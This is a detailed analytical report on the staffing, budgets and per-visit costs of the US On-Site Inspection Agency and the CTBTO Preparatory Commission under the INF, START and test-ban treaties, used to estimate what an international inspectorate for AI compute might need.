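# Staffing and budgets of the US On-Site Inspection Agency and the CTBTO Preparatory Commission, and what they imply for inspecting AI compute

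## The treaties and the two organisations

The On-Site Inspection Agency (OSIA) was a US Defense Department agency that checked treaty compliance by sending American inspectors to Soviet, and later Russian, military sites. It also accompanied the other side's inspectors at American sites. The Preparatory Commission for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) is an international body in Vienna that runs a worldwide system for detecting nuclear explosions, relying mainly on instruments rather than inspectors. Their staffing and budgets offer a starting point for sizing an AI compute inspectorate, a proposed international body that would check declared stocks of AI chips and the data centres that hold them. Interpreting these figures requires knowing the treaties, because they determined how many inspectors could go where, how often, and at whose expense.

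### What the treaties limit

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on 8 December 1987. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and gave the two sides three years from June 1988 to destroy them. The agency's own account, *A Brief History of the On-Site Inspection Agency* (Willford, 1997), reports that the United States had eliminated 846 missiles and the Soviet Union 1,846 by May 1991. Each side could keep the warheads and rework them for weapons outside the treaty, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

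The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which Gorbachev and George H. W. Bush signed on 31 July 1991, limited long-range weapons rather than banning them. Each side could keep up to 1,600 launchers (land-based missiles, submarine missiles and heavy bombers) carrying up to 6,000 warheads. The warhead total depended partly on counting rules. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Costs of Verification and Compliance Under Pending Arms Treaties* (1990) pointed out that a bomber armed only with short-range weapons would count as one warhead, however many it carried. The Soviet Union collapsed before either side had ratified the treaty, and START took effect only on 5 December 1994, with Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan in the Soviet Union's place.

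The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in September 1996, prohibits its parties from carrying out nuclear explosions of any size, anywhere, for military or civil purposes.

### Counting items and detecting events

Inspectors could verify INF and START by counting because the treaties tied weapons to specific places. Under the INF text (Reagan Library, 1987), each side gave the other a list of its missiles and launchers and of the bases, factories and depots that held them. Both sides updated the list every six months. Intermediate-range missiles could be only at those declared sites or in transit between them, for no more than 25 days. A missile found at an undeclared site was therefore a breach, whatever its intended use. At a declared site, inspectors only had to compare the list with what they found.

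The inspections were correspondingly simple. Under the INF inspection protocol (available from the Federation of American Scientists), the host country told the arriving team how many missiles and launchers were on the site and gave it a diagram showing their locations. The team, of at most ten people, could then look into any building, vehicle or container big enough to hold a missile or launcher. It had 24 hours, or 32 if the host country agreed. If a missile was stored in pieces, its longest stage counted as a whole missile.

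This kind of counting depends on objects that are large, fairly few and hard to confuse with anything else. Nuclear cruise missiles at sea did not meet these conditions. Alongside START, the two governments agreed to declare how many they had deployed, up to a limit of 880 each, but without inspections. The Congressional Budget Office saw little prospect of checking the number, because satellites could not easily count the missiles once deployed or tell nuclear ones from conventional ones.

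A test ban has nothing comparable to list, because an explosion is over in an instant and a state that wanted to cheat would be unlikely to test at a declared site. The treaty instead provides for the International Monitoring System (IMS), a planned network of 321 stations and 16 radionuclide laboratories. The stations record shaking in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. They send their data to a centre in Vienna, which analyses them and passes the results to the member states. Inspectors would travel to a particular spot only after that, if something looked suspicious.

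As a result, staffing costs for a counting treaty rise with the number of sites and visits, and fall as sites close. A detection network has to cover the whole planet from the start, and costs about the same each year whether or not anyone conducts a nuclear test.

### The two organisations

The INF Treaty provided for inspections, but the US government had no agency to carry them out. Reagan ordered the Secretary of Defense to create one on 15 January 1988, and OSIA was formally established on 26 January. Its first director, Brigadier General Roland Lajoie, arrived on 1 February. The first inspections began on 1 July, less than six months after Reagan's order.

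OSIA was legally part of the US government. It reported to the Pentagon's acquisition chief, and its inspectors had to be American citizens. Its staff included soldiers, sailors, airmen and civilians. The US government's handbook (GPO, *On-Site Inspection Agency*) lists three civilian deputy directors, who came from the State Department, the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and the FBI. OSIA inspected Soviet bases and also escorted Soviet teams around American ones.

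INF and START were only part of the agency's work, so its staff numbers also reflect other duties. From 1990 it took on the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty, which capped tanks, artillery and aircraft, along with older nuclear-testing treaties and chemical weapons agreements. It also supported the UN's weapons inspectors in Iraq, and in 1992 its Russian linguists helped distribute food and medicine in the former Soviet republics. The agency grew about twentyfold in nine years. Willford attributes much of the growth in 1991 to the European treaty, which involved many inspections and had six official languages.

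The members of the CTBTO Preparatory Commission are the states that have signed the test ban treaty, now 187. The signatories set it up in New York on 19 November 1996 (CTBTO, *The Organization*). The treaty provides for a permanent organisation that will exist only once the treaty takes effect. The signatories wanted the verification system fully working by then (Mayhew and Höfter, *Navigating the CTBTO*), so they created the Commission as an interim body to build it.

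The treaty is not yet in force. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states named in its second annex have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear power or research reactors at the time. As of November 2024, nine had still not ratified it, including the United States, Russia and China. The Commission has therefore spent three decades preparing. It runs stations and distributes data, but no state can yet demand an on-site inspection under the treaty, and the Commission's inspection division writes manuals, maintains equipment and holds exercises.

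Member states govern the Commission through a plenary that tries to decide by consensus. Two working groups prepare its decisions, one on money and administration and the other on verification. The Provisional Technical Secretariat, a staff of international civil servants from some 93 countries, does the daily work. Most of the Commission's funding comes from assessed contributions, the share of the budget that each member state is billed.

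### What became of them

The Pentagon merged OSIA into the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency in October 1998. The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after finding that Russia had broken it with a ground-launched cruise missile, the 9M729. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* sets out that finding. START ran its planned 15 years and expired in December 2009. Its successor, New START, took effect in 2011 and expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026) observed that week, in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, that this left Washington and Moscow without a bilateral limit on strategic arms for the first time in decades.

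Nothing has replaced it. On 19 November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese presidents agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits on arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). OSIA's figures therefore describe work that has ended, while the Commission is still operating.

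### Kinds of inspection

For most of the Cold War, the superpowers monitored each other from outside with their own satellites, reconnaissance aircraft, ground stations and ships, known as national technical means. Moscow regarded inspectors on its soil as spies. Until around 1980, Washington asked for "adequate" verification, meaning enough to catch militarily important violations. The Reagan administration wanted to be nearly certain of catching any violation, and satellites cannot see inside a building or measure what leaves a factory. The Congressional Budget Office was not fully persuaded by the case against national technical means. It noted that they had caught the very Soviet violations that critics complained of, and that the real problem was Moscow's unwillingness to stop. The demand for on-site inspection remained, and the INF Treaty provided for it.

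Most visits under INF and START were routine inspections, which checked the declared inventory and implied no suspicion. The first at each site was the baseline inspection, which confirmed the initial inventory. Under INF, each side had 60 days to inspect all of the other's declared bases. The Americans had 133 to inspect and the Soviets had 31. START allowed 120 days. After a side removed all its treaty-limited equipment from a site, a close-out inspection confirmed the removal. Other teams watched the missiles being destroyed.

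Quota inspections, which were short-notice visits drawn from a fixed yearly allowance, followed the baseline inspections. INF allowed each side 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five and 10 a year for the last five, 185 in all. The inspectors chose the site and announced it late. A START team gave at least 16 hours' notice of its arrival and named the site only after landing. Under INF, the host had nine hours to get the team to the site once it was named. The allowance covered only a fraction of the Soviet sites each year, so deterrence depended on the host not knowing which site would be next.

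A challenge inspection follows from a suspicion of cheating and can take place at a declared or an undeclared site. INF had none. START provided for some, called suspect-site inspections, and all on-site inspections under the test ban would be challenge inspections. They are the hardest kind to agree on, because the suspected site may hold secrets unrelated to the treaty. The Congressional Budget Office expected hosts to get extra time to cover sensitive equipment, and perhaps a right to refuse if they addressed the suspicion in another way, such as by opening a factory's records of materials and output.

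Portal monitoring is a permanent watch by resident inspectors over what leaves a factory's gates. It was needed because the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, which had built the banned SS-20 missile, went on making the permitted SS-25, and the two looked enough alike from outside that an SS-20 could have been shipped out among them. An American team moved there in 1988. In return, the Soviets monitored the Hercules plant at Magna, Utah, which had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II. Lifflander (2012), in *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty*, describes thirty Soviet inspectors moving to Utah to check every departing vehicle long enough to hold a banned missile. They and their successors stayed until 31 May 2001, when the INF inspection rights expired, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA).

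For every one of these inspections on foreign soil, the inspected side provided escorts, who met the inspectors at the airport and stayed with them until they left. Under START, inspectors could speak to site staff only through the escorts. Escort teams were generally about as large as the inspection teams, so a visit by ten inspectors occupied about twenty people, not counting staff at the base.

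### Who pays

In a bilateral inspection, the inspecting side pays its own staff and their travel to the point of entry, the airport where the treaty allows them to enter the country. From there, the host pays for transport, escorts, food and lodging. The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* sets out the START rules, under which the host also parks and guards the inspectors' aircraft without charge, but the inspecting side buys the fuel.

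For portal monitors, who stay for weeks at a time, most of the burden shifts back to the side that sent them.

| Expense under START | Visiting team | Portal monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, and travel to the point of entry | Inspecting side | Inspecting side |
| Escorts | Host | Host |
| Food and lodging | Host | Inspecting side |
| Transport between the point of entry and the site | Host | Inspecting side |
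| Medical care at the site | Host | Inspecting side |
| Utilities and upkeep of the monitoring system | Does not arise | Inspecting side |

The two sides offset much of what they owed each other for such services instead of paying it. The U.S. State Department's *Annex 14 Settlement of Accounts* (2002) required them to exchange itemised lists every quarter. If each had provided goods and services of similar quantity and quality in a given category, they signed a confirmation and neither paid. Otherwise, the side with the higher costs billed the other for the difference. OSIA kept these accounts for the United States.

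Barter of this sort is one reason to distinguish between budget, expenditure and full economic cost. A budget is what a government or a group of member states approves for a period. Expenditure is what the organisation pays out, which can differ from the budget. Members of the test-ban Commission, for example, paid over 90 per cent of their assessed contributions in both 2022 and 2023, but many were in arrears. The full economic cost is the value of everything the work uses up, whoever pays for it. The Congressional Budget Office described it as what the government might pay a private firm to do the whole job. If an Air Force crew carries inspectors to Moscow on a flight that also counts as training, the economic cost includes the aircraft and the crew, but OSIA's budget may not include either.

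Economic cost also depends on which expenses one attributes to the treaty. The same office excluded the cost of retiring old submarines, because the Navy would have scrapped them anyway, but included the cost of cutting out their missile tubes, which only START required.

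## How many people the On-Site Inspection Agency employed and what it was given to spend

OSIA started in February 1988 with about 40 people and had more than 840 by the end of 1996. Only part of that growth came from the INF and START treaties. The agency's budget seems to have grown much more slowly than its staff, partly because the armed services kept paying the military personnel who worked there.

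### Finding the first inspectors

The first estimates of the agency's staff and budget were higher than what followed. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 2019), a history written for the agency in 1993, puts them at up to 400 people and more than $120 million a year. A ten-person task force under the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed services, worked from the treaty's limits, which let each side name up to 200 inspectors for site visits, another 200 for portal monitoring and 200 aircrew. The United States would also need escorts, managers and logistics staff.

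The task force had to decide which part of the government could supply these people. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, a civilian body that advised on treaties, had 188 employees and a budget of $29 million, and would probably have had to borrow Defense Department staff for up to three years. The Defense Department had 3.3 million people, and the task force thought the department could set up an inspection agency within 90 days. The service chiefs' worry about Soviet inspectors on their bases was another reason to choose the Defense Department.

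By mid-March 1988, five weeks after the first staff arrived, OSIA had identified 200 inspectors, 50 escorts, some of the portal monitors, and teams to watch missiles being destroyed. It was still badly short of support and logistics staff, and people normally worked 60 to 70 hours a week that spring.

These inspectors cannot all have been permanent staff. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Report on the Fiscal Year 1989 Evaluation* (1989) puts OSIA's total staff that year at about 200, fewer than the inspectors and escorts it had already picked. Some inspectors presumably kept their jobs elsewhere and joined for particular trips. *Arms Control* (1991), a review of INF by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), confirms that the treaty work used both civilians and military personnel on temporary duty.

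### Who they were

A standard ten-person inspection team had a chief, a deputy, at least two linguists and several specialists. Brigadier General Lajoie, the first director, interviewed and chose each of the first 20 team chiefs. Teams in the Soviet Union would have no direct contact with their superiors, and he had no time to write full procedures or design a thorough training programme, so he looked for people who knew the Soviet Union and, above all, whose judgement he trusted. Most of the chiefs had at least 15 years of service, an advanced degree, good Russian and experience of commanding small units. The chief decided when to begin and end an inspection, within the treaty's time limits, and signed the official report.

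The chiefs then helped test and interview candidates for the rest of the team. Some of the first officers had served in the American missile units that the treaty was about to abolish. Others had been military attachés in Moscow or members of the US Military Liaison Mission in Berlin. Many of the enlisted staff were Russian linguists who, according to Willford, both interpreted for American inspectors in the Soviet Union and escorted Soviet inspectors in the United States.

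The agency needed many other people to get a team of ten to a missile base. A support directorate handled personnel, budgets, purchasing, travel and military flights. Field offices in Frankfurt and at Travis Air Force Base in California sent escorts to meet Soviet teams. American teams bound for the western Soviet Union assembled in Frankfurt, and those bound for the east assembled at Yokota Air Base near Tokyo. A new unit in the US embassy in Moscow met each American team on arrival, as the treaty required. Within a year or so, these offices spanned 19 time zones, and the agency had about 200 employees.

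### Training and mock inspections

Most of the first inspectors took a course taught by INF negotiators, Soviet specialists and senior policy officials. A group of military linguists also completed intensive Russian training. Between 15 April and 9 June 1988, OSIA held full-scale mock inspections at all 31 American INF sites in the United States and Europe, with help from the Army and Air Force. OSIA used these exercises to work out the procedures as well as practise them, since nobody had inspected a Soviet missile base under a treaty before.

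OSIA rehearsed even more for the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty (CFE). It began mock inspections in May 1991 and had held about 100 by the time the treaty took effect in 1992. In the 120-day baseline period that followed, OSIA carried out 44 real inspections and American bases in Europe received 23, fewer in total than the rehearsals.

Preparation for START lasted much longer than planned because the Soviet collapse kept the treaty from taking effect until more than three years after it was signed. In 1994, OSIA was on its fifth round of mock inspections. One was a large exercise at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota, which inspectors from the other four START states were invited to watch. An inspectorate has to either keep its trained staff through a delay like this or recruit and train again when the treaty takes effect.

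Congress found that the United States had not been fully prepared for the personnel needs of the INF Treaty, so it ordered OSIA's director to build a database of people who could take part in future inspections. According to the U.S. Code's *Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, the database was to list government staff OSIA could borrow and outsiders it could hire, along with their language and technical skills.

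GAO saw a need to identify and hire fully trained inspectors, escorts and linguists four to six months before a treaty takes effect, and to provide start-up money before ratification. OSIA fell well short of that, because the INF Treaty took effect on 1 June 1988, less than four months after the agency's first 40 people reported for work, and most of them still had to learn the job. They had a little more time only because the treaty set a 30-day gap before the first inspections.

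### Why the staff kept growing

| Date | Staff | Main reasons for the size |
|---|---|---|
| February 1988 | About 40 | Preparing for INF |
| Fiscal 1989 | About 200 | First full year of INF inspections |
| End of 1990 | 241 | INF, with early planning for other treaties |
| End of 1991 | 517 | Preparing for CFE, START and other agreements |
| 1992 | Over 600 | CFE inspections begin; further new duties |
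| End of 1996 | Over 840 | START, CFE and many smaller tasks |

INF inspections cannot explain why OSIA was doubling its staff in 1991, because their number had fallen by more than half in two years. American teams carried out 244 inspections in the year to May 1989 and Soviet teams 96, or 340 altogether. In the year to May 1991 the figures were 75 and 65, or 140 altogether. These yearly numbers are derived from the running totals in Harahan's chronology.

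The agency grew because President George H. W. Bush had ordered preparations in May 1990 for its new treaties, none of which was yet in force. CFE in particular required more team chiefs, inspectors and linguists, as well as liaison officers to deal with allied governments. OSIA's European detachment grew from 20 people to 120. If all of that growth took place in 1991, it accounted for more than a third of the 276 people the agency added that year.

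A count of American inspections would leave out some of this work. In the four months to March 1996, the United States led 38 CFE inspections in the former Warsaw Pact countries and hosted 11 at its own installations. OSIA also sent liaison officers on 71 missions in that period to support inspections by eastern countries elsewhere in western Europe. Inspectors there might have come across American facilities or equipment, even though they were not visiting American installations.

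Other tasks had little to do with inspection. From April to August 1992, 120 OSIA people, up to a fifth of the agency, worked on the second phase of the food and medicine airlift to the former Soviet republics. By 1996 the agency was also helping with arms control in Bosnia, preparing for observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty and advising American defence companies on how to protect their secrets from foreign inspectors.

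START brought a lot of new work. During its baseline period, from March to June 1995, OSIA carried out 73 inspections in the former Soviet Union and escorted 36 in the United States. Even so, dividing OSIA's 840 people in 1996 by the number of missile inspections would greatly exaggerate how many people each visit required. The figures for 1989 and 1990 are a better guide to the staffing INF required. About 200 permanent staff, with temporary help, handled the 340 inspections of the first treaty year and also ran the portal monitoring. Even in 1990, some of the 241 people were already planning for other treaties.

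### What the agency had to spend

The Defense Nuclear Agency, another part of the Pentagon, administered OSIA's funds until 1990, and OSIA hired its first official comptroller only in June 1991. GAO found treaty costs hard to identify because the agencies involved did not always record them separately.

A December 1989 law authorised appropriations specifically for OSIA for fiscal 1990 and 1991. From December 1991, any notice to Congress of a plan to move money out of or within the agency's budget also had to go to the two foreign affairs committees.

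The Department of Defense Inspector General put OSIA's operation and maintenance budget, which pays for day-to-day running costs, at $40 million in fiscal 1989. This is the best single figure for the INF years. US fiscal years run from October to September, so fiscal 1989 began in October 1988. Most of the later figures come from Krass's *The Costs, Risks, and Benefits of Arms Control* (1996), which drew on an OSIA briefing chart from January 1995. The table gives them in the dollars of the time.

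| Fiscal year | Amount | What it covers | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | $40 million | Operation and maintenance | Budget |
| 1994 | $8.6 million | CFE work only | OSIA's own attribution |
| 1995 | About $4 million | Staying ready to monitor nuclear tests | Budget share |
| 1995 | About $50 million | Whole agency | Inferred |
| 2001 | $150 million | Whole agency | Projection made in 1995 |
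| 2001 | Over $75 million | Chemical weapons inspections | Inferred from the projection |
| 2001 | $8.5 million | Open Skies | Projection made in 1995 |

The $50 million for 1995 is inferred from Krass's statement that the $4 million for nuclear testing was approximately 8 per cent of the budget. Both numbers are rounded, so the total could be from about $41 million to $60 million. Gregory Govan, who had just stepped down as director, said in 1995 only that the budget was under $100 million. That is consistent with $50 million, but an odd way to describe a budget of that size. The inferred total may leave out something that Govan included, so the budget may have been well above $50 million.

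Both countries had stopped testing, so the $4 million paid for no inspections. OSIA spent it on staying ready to resume monitoring if testing restarted. This was almost half of what the agency had spent on all its CFE work the previous year.

CFE took a smaller share of the money than its effect on staffing would suggest. The $8.6 million for CFE in 1994 equals about a sixth of the inferred 1995 budget. That amount excluded inspectors' pay because all American CFE inspectors were military, and American teams inspected only in Europe, often jointly with allies. Subtracting CFE and nuclear testing from the inferred total leaves roughly $37 million for INF, START and everything else, an approximation because it combines two fiscal years.

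The same accounting distorts any figure for spending per employee. In 1989, $40 million for about 200 people came to $200,000 each. In 1995, $50 million for between 600 and 840 people came to between $60,000 and $83,000 each. The figure fell because INF was in its most expensive phase in 1989, with missiles being destroyed and the portal monitoring sites still being set up, and because the armed services paid many of the people who joined later. Neither figure measures what an inspector would cost an organisation that had to pay its own staff.

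More than half of the $150 million projected for 2001 was for chemical weapons inspections. Nearly all of those inspections fell under an agreement between Washington and Moscow to destroy most of their stockpiles, which had still not taken effect when Krass was writing. Excluding chemical inspections and Open Skies, less than $67 million was projected for INF, START, CFE and all the agency's other work. OSIA never had a 2001 budget to compare with the projection, because the Pentagon merged it into the Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 1998.

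## The cost of a site inspection and of permanent monitoring at a factory gate

A short-notice American inspection of a Soviet missile site cost roughly $60,000 to $95,000 in 1990 dollars, including the inspectors' pay. Keeping a team at the gate of one missile factory cost about $10 million a year. Most of the difference is labour, because a visiting team went home after about a week, while the factory gate needed some 30 people every day of the year. These figures cover only the side that sent the inspectors, and the host's costs were generally higher.

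### What one visit cost

Most American INF teams met in Washington and flew to Frankfurt, where, according to Harahan, OSIA's field office issued the equipment the treaty allowed and gave final instructions. By then the Soviet side knew a team was coming, but not where it was going. The team named a site after landing in Moscow, reached it within nine hours, spent up to 24 hours counting, and went home once its chief had signed the report.

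The Congressional Budget Office found that most INF inspections lasted seven days, counting travel and briefings. It doubled this to allow for preparation, debriefing and rest. It priced a military inspector at $250 a day, including salary, benefits, living allowance, overtime and hardship pay. For a team of ten, the sum is:

10 people × 14 days × $250 = $35,000

One visit therefore used 140 person-days, of which the inspectors spent only about ten at the site. The office also guessed at a lower figure of $10,000 for START and CFE, under which one team might inspect two to four sites on a single trip. This figure assumes two days per visit instead of seven.

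Transport to a Warsaw Pact base added $12,000 to $80,000, including wear on the aircraft. The office assumed that a military cargo plane cost $50 million to $100 million and would fly 100 days a year for 50 years, so each long flight used up $10,000 to $20,000 of its value. Pay and transport together cost $22,000 to $115,000 a visit, or at least $47,000 if the trip took the full week.

A year later, when GAO had three full years of inspections to draw on, it expected the American quota inspections from 1991 to 2001 to cost $7.5 million in all, according to Krass. INF allowed 15 inspections a year for the first five of those years and 10 a year for the other five, or 125 in total, so the average is $60,000 per inspection allowed.

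That falls near the middle of the Congressional Budget Office's range, but the two estimates cover different costs. GAO left out the salaries of full-time military personnel, everyone on temporary duty and some civilians. Adding the full $35,000 for personnel would bring the cost to $95,000. This is probably a little too high, because the $35,000 includes living allowances that GAO may already have counted. A range of $60,000 to $95,000 works out at about $430 to $680 per person-day.

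A Congressional Budget Office estimate provides a rough check on this. It put the cost of all the baseline and close-out inspections of Soviet bases at $15 million to $25 million. Two visits to each of the 117 Soviet sites would make 234 inspections, at $64,000 to $107,000 each.

Inspectors could have saved the most on air travel. In a US Air Force thesis, *Logistics Support for U.S. Perimeter and Portal Monitoring Sites*, Trembley (1990) reports that OSIA paid military and commercial carriers about $11 million in fiscal 1989 to move American and Soviet teams and their equipment. That was about a fifth of the agency's budget, which Trembley puts at just over $50 million. The Inspector General's figure of $40 million for the same year covered only operation and maintenance. The Soviet Union sent many of its inspectors on ordinary Aeroflot flights, which were cheaper but made inspections somewhat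 less of a surprise. According to Krass, the American preference for military aircraft over commercial flights added about $3 million to the cost of carrying out the CFE treaty.

The table gives the Congressional Budget Office's cost ranges for American teams at Soviet or other Warsaw Pact sites, in thousands of 1990 dollars. The INF Treaty had no suspect-site inspections, so the row for them is an estimate.

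| Type of inspection | People | Days | Personnel | Transport | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quota | 10 | 2–7 | 10–35 | 12–80 | 22–115 |
| Suspect site | 10 | 4–7 | 20–35 | 20–80 | 40–115 |
| Destruction of missiles | 10–15 | 21 | 105–160 | 45–80 | 150–240 |
| One portal-monitoring rotation | 30 | 21 | 600–700 | 45–80 | 645–780 |

Watching missiles being destroyed was expensive because the inspectors stayed for three weeks. CFE inspections cost less because inspectors didn't stay to watch the tanks being destroyed. Krass describes them recording the tanks' factory serial numbers, leaving, and coming back to check the same numbers on the wreckage. Their pay was also lower than it might have been under a more technical treaty, because an officer who knows tanks earns less than a missile engineer.

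### The opening surge

An inspectorate needs far more people in its first months than later. American inspectors had to check 133 Soviet bases during the INF Treaty's 60-day baseline period. These bases occupied 117 sites, and the On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) lists 117 American baseline inspections, or about two a day, in addition to the escort work at 31 American bases.

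If every visit had taken an inspector two weeks, including preparation and rest, each inspector could have made four in the 60 days. Covering 117 sites with teams of ten would then have taken almost 300 inspectors, but OSIA had picked about 200. It must have cut the rest periods or sent teams to more than one site per trip. Trembley counts 87 Air Force flights to the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe in the baseline period, 30 fewer than the inspections, which suggests that some flights served more than one inspection.

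Quota inspections needed far fewer people. Twenty visits a year at 140 person-days each come to 2,800 person-days, or full-time work for about 13 people who each work 220 days a year. Watching the destruction of missiles took many more inspectors. American teams made 137 such visits, all in the first three years. If each visit lasted three weeks and involved at least ten people, with the same allowance for preparation and rest, the visits took more than 19,000 person-days a year, or full-time work for nearly 90 people.

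START's baseline period lasted 120 days, twice as long as INF's. The 73 American inspections and 36 escorted visits together averaged slightly less than one a day, compared with about two and a half under INF. Willford reports that the two sides finished on time, except for one visit they postponed because the site was close to the fighting in Chechnya.

If each visit took two weeks, an inspector could make eight in 120 days, so about 90 people could have covered all 73 American inspections. Fitting the same visits into 60 days would have taken twice as many people. Negotiators can therefore halve the number of inspectors needed for the opening inspections by doubling the time allowed, although the other side's inventory then stays unconfirmed for longer.

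### Yearly quotas after the opening

The INF Treaty had allowed each side 105 quota inspections by June 1994, and according to the On-Site Inspection Agency, both sides carried out all of them. Krass reports that US policy was to carry out every inspection a treaty allowed, but he questioned whether the remaining INF visits were worth making. Dropping them would have saved little, because ten visits a year cost less than $1 million.

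START had more kinds of inspection, because both sides kept some of the weapons it covered. After the baseline, Willford lists the following:

- data update inspections, which checked the number of weapons at active sites
- new facility inspections
- close-out inspections
- suspect-site inspections
- reentry vehicle inspections, which checked how many warheads a missile carried

The year before the treaty was signed, the Congressional Budget Office expected each country to receive 25 to 35 short-notice visits a year, 10 to 15 special checks of what missiles and bombers carried, and 10 to 20 suspect-site visits, for a total of 45 to 70. At $60,000 to $95,000 per visit, the American share would have cost $2.7 million to $6.7 million a year.

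The final treaty had weaker rules on suspect sites. Krass explains that the United States settled for "special access visits", partly because of the cost. As the Congressional Budget Office had expected, the host country got extra time and a qualified right to refuse.

New START allowed each side only 18 inspections a year. Under the procedures published by the U.S. Department of Defense, up to ten were Type One inspections, at bases with deployed weapons, and up to eight were Type Two, at places that held only non-deployed ones. At the INF price per inspection, 18 inspections would have cost between $1.1 million and $1.7 million a year in 1990 dollars.

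### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

American negotiators pressed particularly hard for portal monitoring, according to *A Status Report on INF Inspections*. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 were hard to tell apart at Votkinsk because their first stages, containers and railcars were similar. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of Harahan's history, gives the main differences: the SS-25 had three stages rather than two, and its second stage was 3.07 metres long, 20 centimetres longer than the SS-20's.

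The inspectors patrolled the plant's perimeter and watched its gates around the clock, but they could not enter the plant. They could weigh, measure and scan any railcar large and heavy enough to carry a banned missile. Eight times a year they could choose a missile, have the end of its container opened and look inside. The plant's managers could not know which missile the inspectors would choose, so hiding an SS-20 in any container risked discovery.

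The scanner, a large X-ray machine called Cargoscan, had to distinguish the two missiles without revealing secrets about the SS-25, which the Soviet Union was still building and deploying. The Soviets worried that it would reveal too much. It was not in place until early 1990, about a year and a half after the first inspectors arrived. The Moscow Times (2015) describes it as the only part of INF verification that ran late, and says that treaty opponents such as Senator Jesse Helms used the delay to argue that arms control could not be verified.

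The Congressional Budget Office put the cost of the Cargoscan X-ray machine at roughly $40 million, including research and development. Trembley puts the whole Votkinsk monitoring system at $12.4 million, excluding research, development and testing. If that includes Cargoscan, development accounted for more than $27 million of the $40 million, and a second machine would have been much cheaper. The Soviet inspectors at Magna had no X-ray machine. They relied on visual inspection, apparently because they trusted it and wanted to save money.

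The first American team, of 24 people, arrived on 2 July 1988 with portable equipment. Over the next 15 months, American and Soviet aircraft delivered more than 400 tons of equipment and supplies, at a cost of about $1.1 million. One set of nine flights carried furniture. Trembley concluded that an American site in the Soviet Union would have to import almost everything it used, because local suppliers could not reliably provide even basic food of the expected quality.

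Once running, the site had five military officers and about 23 contractors, most from a subsidiary of Hughes Aircraft. A new team took over about every three weeks. The Congressional Budget Office estimated 15 rotations a year and priced a contractor at $500 a day, twice as much as a military inspector. At that rate, 30 contractors for three weeks, with the time doubled as before, cost $630,000, which is within the office's range of $600,000 to $700,000 per rotation. With transport, 15 rotations cost between $9.7 million and $11.7 million a year.

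OSIA's actual spending was similar. Trembley reports more than $10 million for setting up, running and supplying the site between June 1988 and July 1989, although part of that was a one-time expense.

### How portal monitoring compares with visits

Krass cites a GAO estimate of $12.4 million a year, in 1989 dollars, for portal monitoring at Votkinsk and Magna together, and says this was about ten times the cost of a full year's quota inspections. That ratio holds for a year with 20 visits, which cost $1.2 million at $60,000 each. Portal monitoring cost about 14 times as much as the inspections in a year with 15 visits, and about 21 times as much in a year with 10.

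This comparison has two problems. The $12.4 million covers both American monitoring at Votkinsk and American escorts at Magna, whereas the $60,000 covers only American visits to the other side. The yearly figure is also suspiciously close to the $12,409,591 that Trembley gives for buying the Votkinsk equipment. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have mistaken a one-time cost for an annual one. $12.4 million a year looks low for two sites, although GAO's omission of most salaries could explain that.

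Comparing labour avoids both problems. Thirty people on duty every day of the year make 10,950 person-days, or 21,900 with the allowance for preparation and rest. Twenty quota inspections took 2,800 person-days and ten took 1,400. Using the larger figure for monitoring, one gate took about 8 to 16 times as much labour as a year's quota inspections, so Krass's estimate of ten times seems about right even if the $12.4 million figure is wrong.

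Under portal monitoring, a team at the factory gate can check every railcar, while inspectors who visit 20 times a year may miss a missile that leaves between visits. Krass doubted that the extra coverage was worth the money. He argued that by the late 1980s neither side had any military reason to cheat on the INF Treaty, and both had strong political reasons to make it work.

### Pavlohrad

START led to a second American monitoring site, at a missile factory in Pavlohrad, Ukraine, that had assembled the SS-24. On 12 January 1995 OSIA's director arrived with a team of 26. The agency flew more than 140,000 pounds (about 64 tonnes) of equipment and supplies from Germany to Dnipropetrovsk, then trucked them to the factory.

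Ukraine had announced in November 1992 that the plant no longer made the missile, and it read the treaty as requiring the monitors to leave by 31 May 1995. The United States believed it was entitled to a full year of monitoring after production ended, and that it had had no chance to use that right before START took effect. According to Willford, the disagreement reached a summit in Kyiv, where President Clinton agreed to end the monitoring. In return, Ukraine accepted periodic suspect-site inspections at the plant to confirm that production had not restarted.

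The monitors stopped work on 31 May, less than five months after starting, and OSIA took another three to four weeks to remove its people and equipment. The 26 people worked about 3,600 person-days at the site, or 7,200 with the usual allowance for preparation and rest. That labour could have staffed about 50 week-long visits by teams of ten. Occasional visits were probably the better choice from the start for a factory that had already stopped making missiles.

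### Why later treaties used less of it

In 1990 the Congressional Budget Office expected START to include portal monitoring at four or five sites in each country, with 60 to 80 team rotations a year. If each rotation cost as much as it did under the INF Treaty, the American teams alone would have cost between $39 million and $62 million a year. All the short-notice visits the office expected American inspectors to make would have cost less than $7 million. A White House official quoted by Trembley put the cost of monitoring one factory in each country at $500 million over 15 years.

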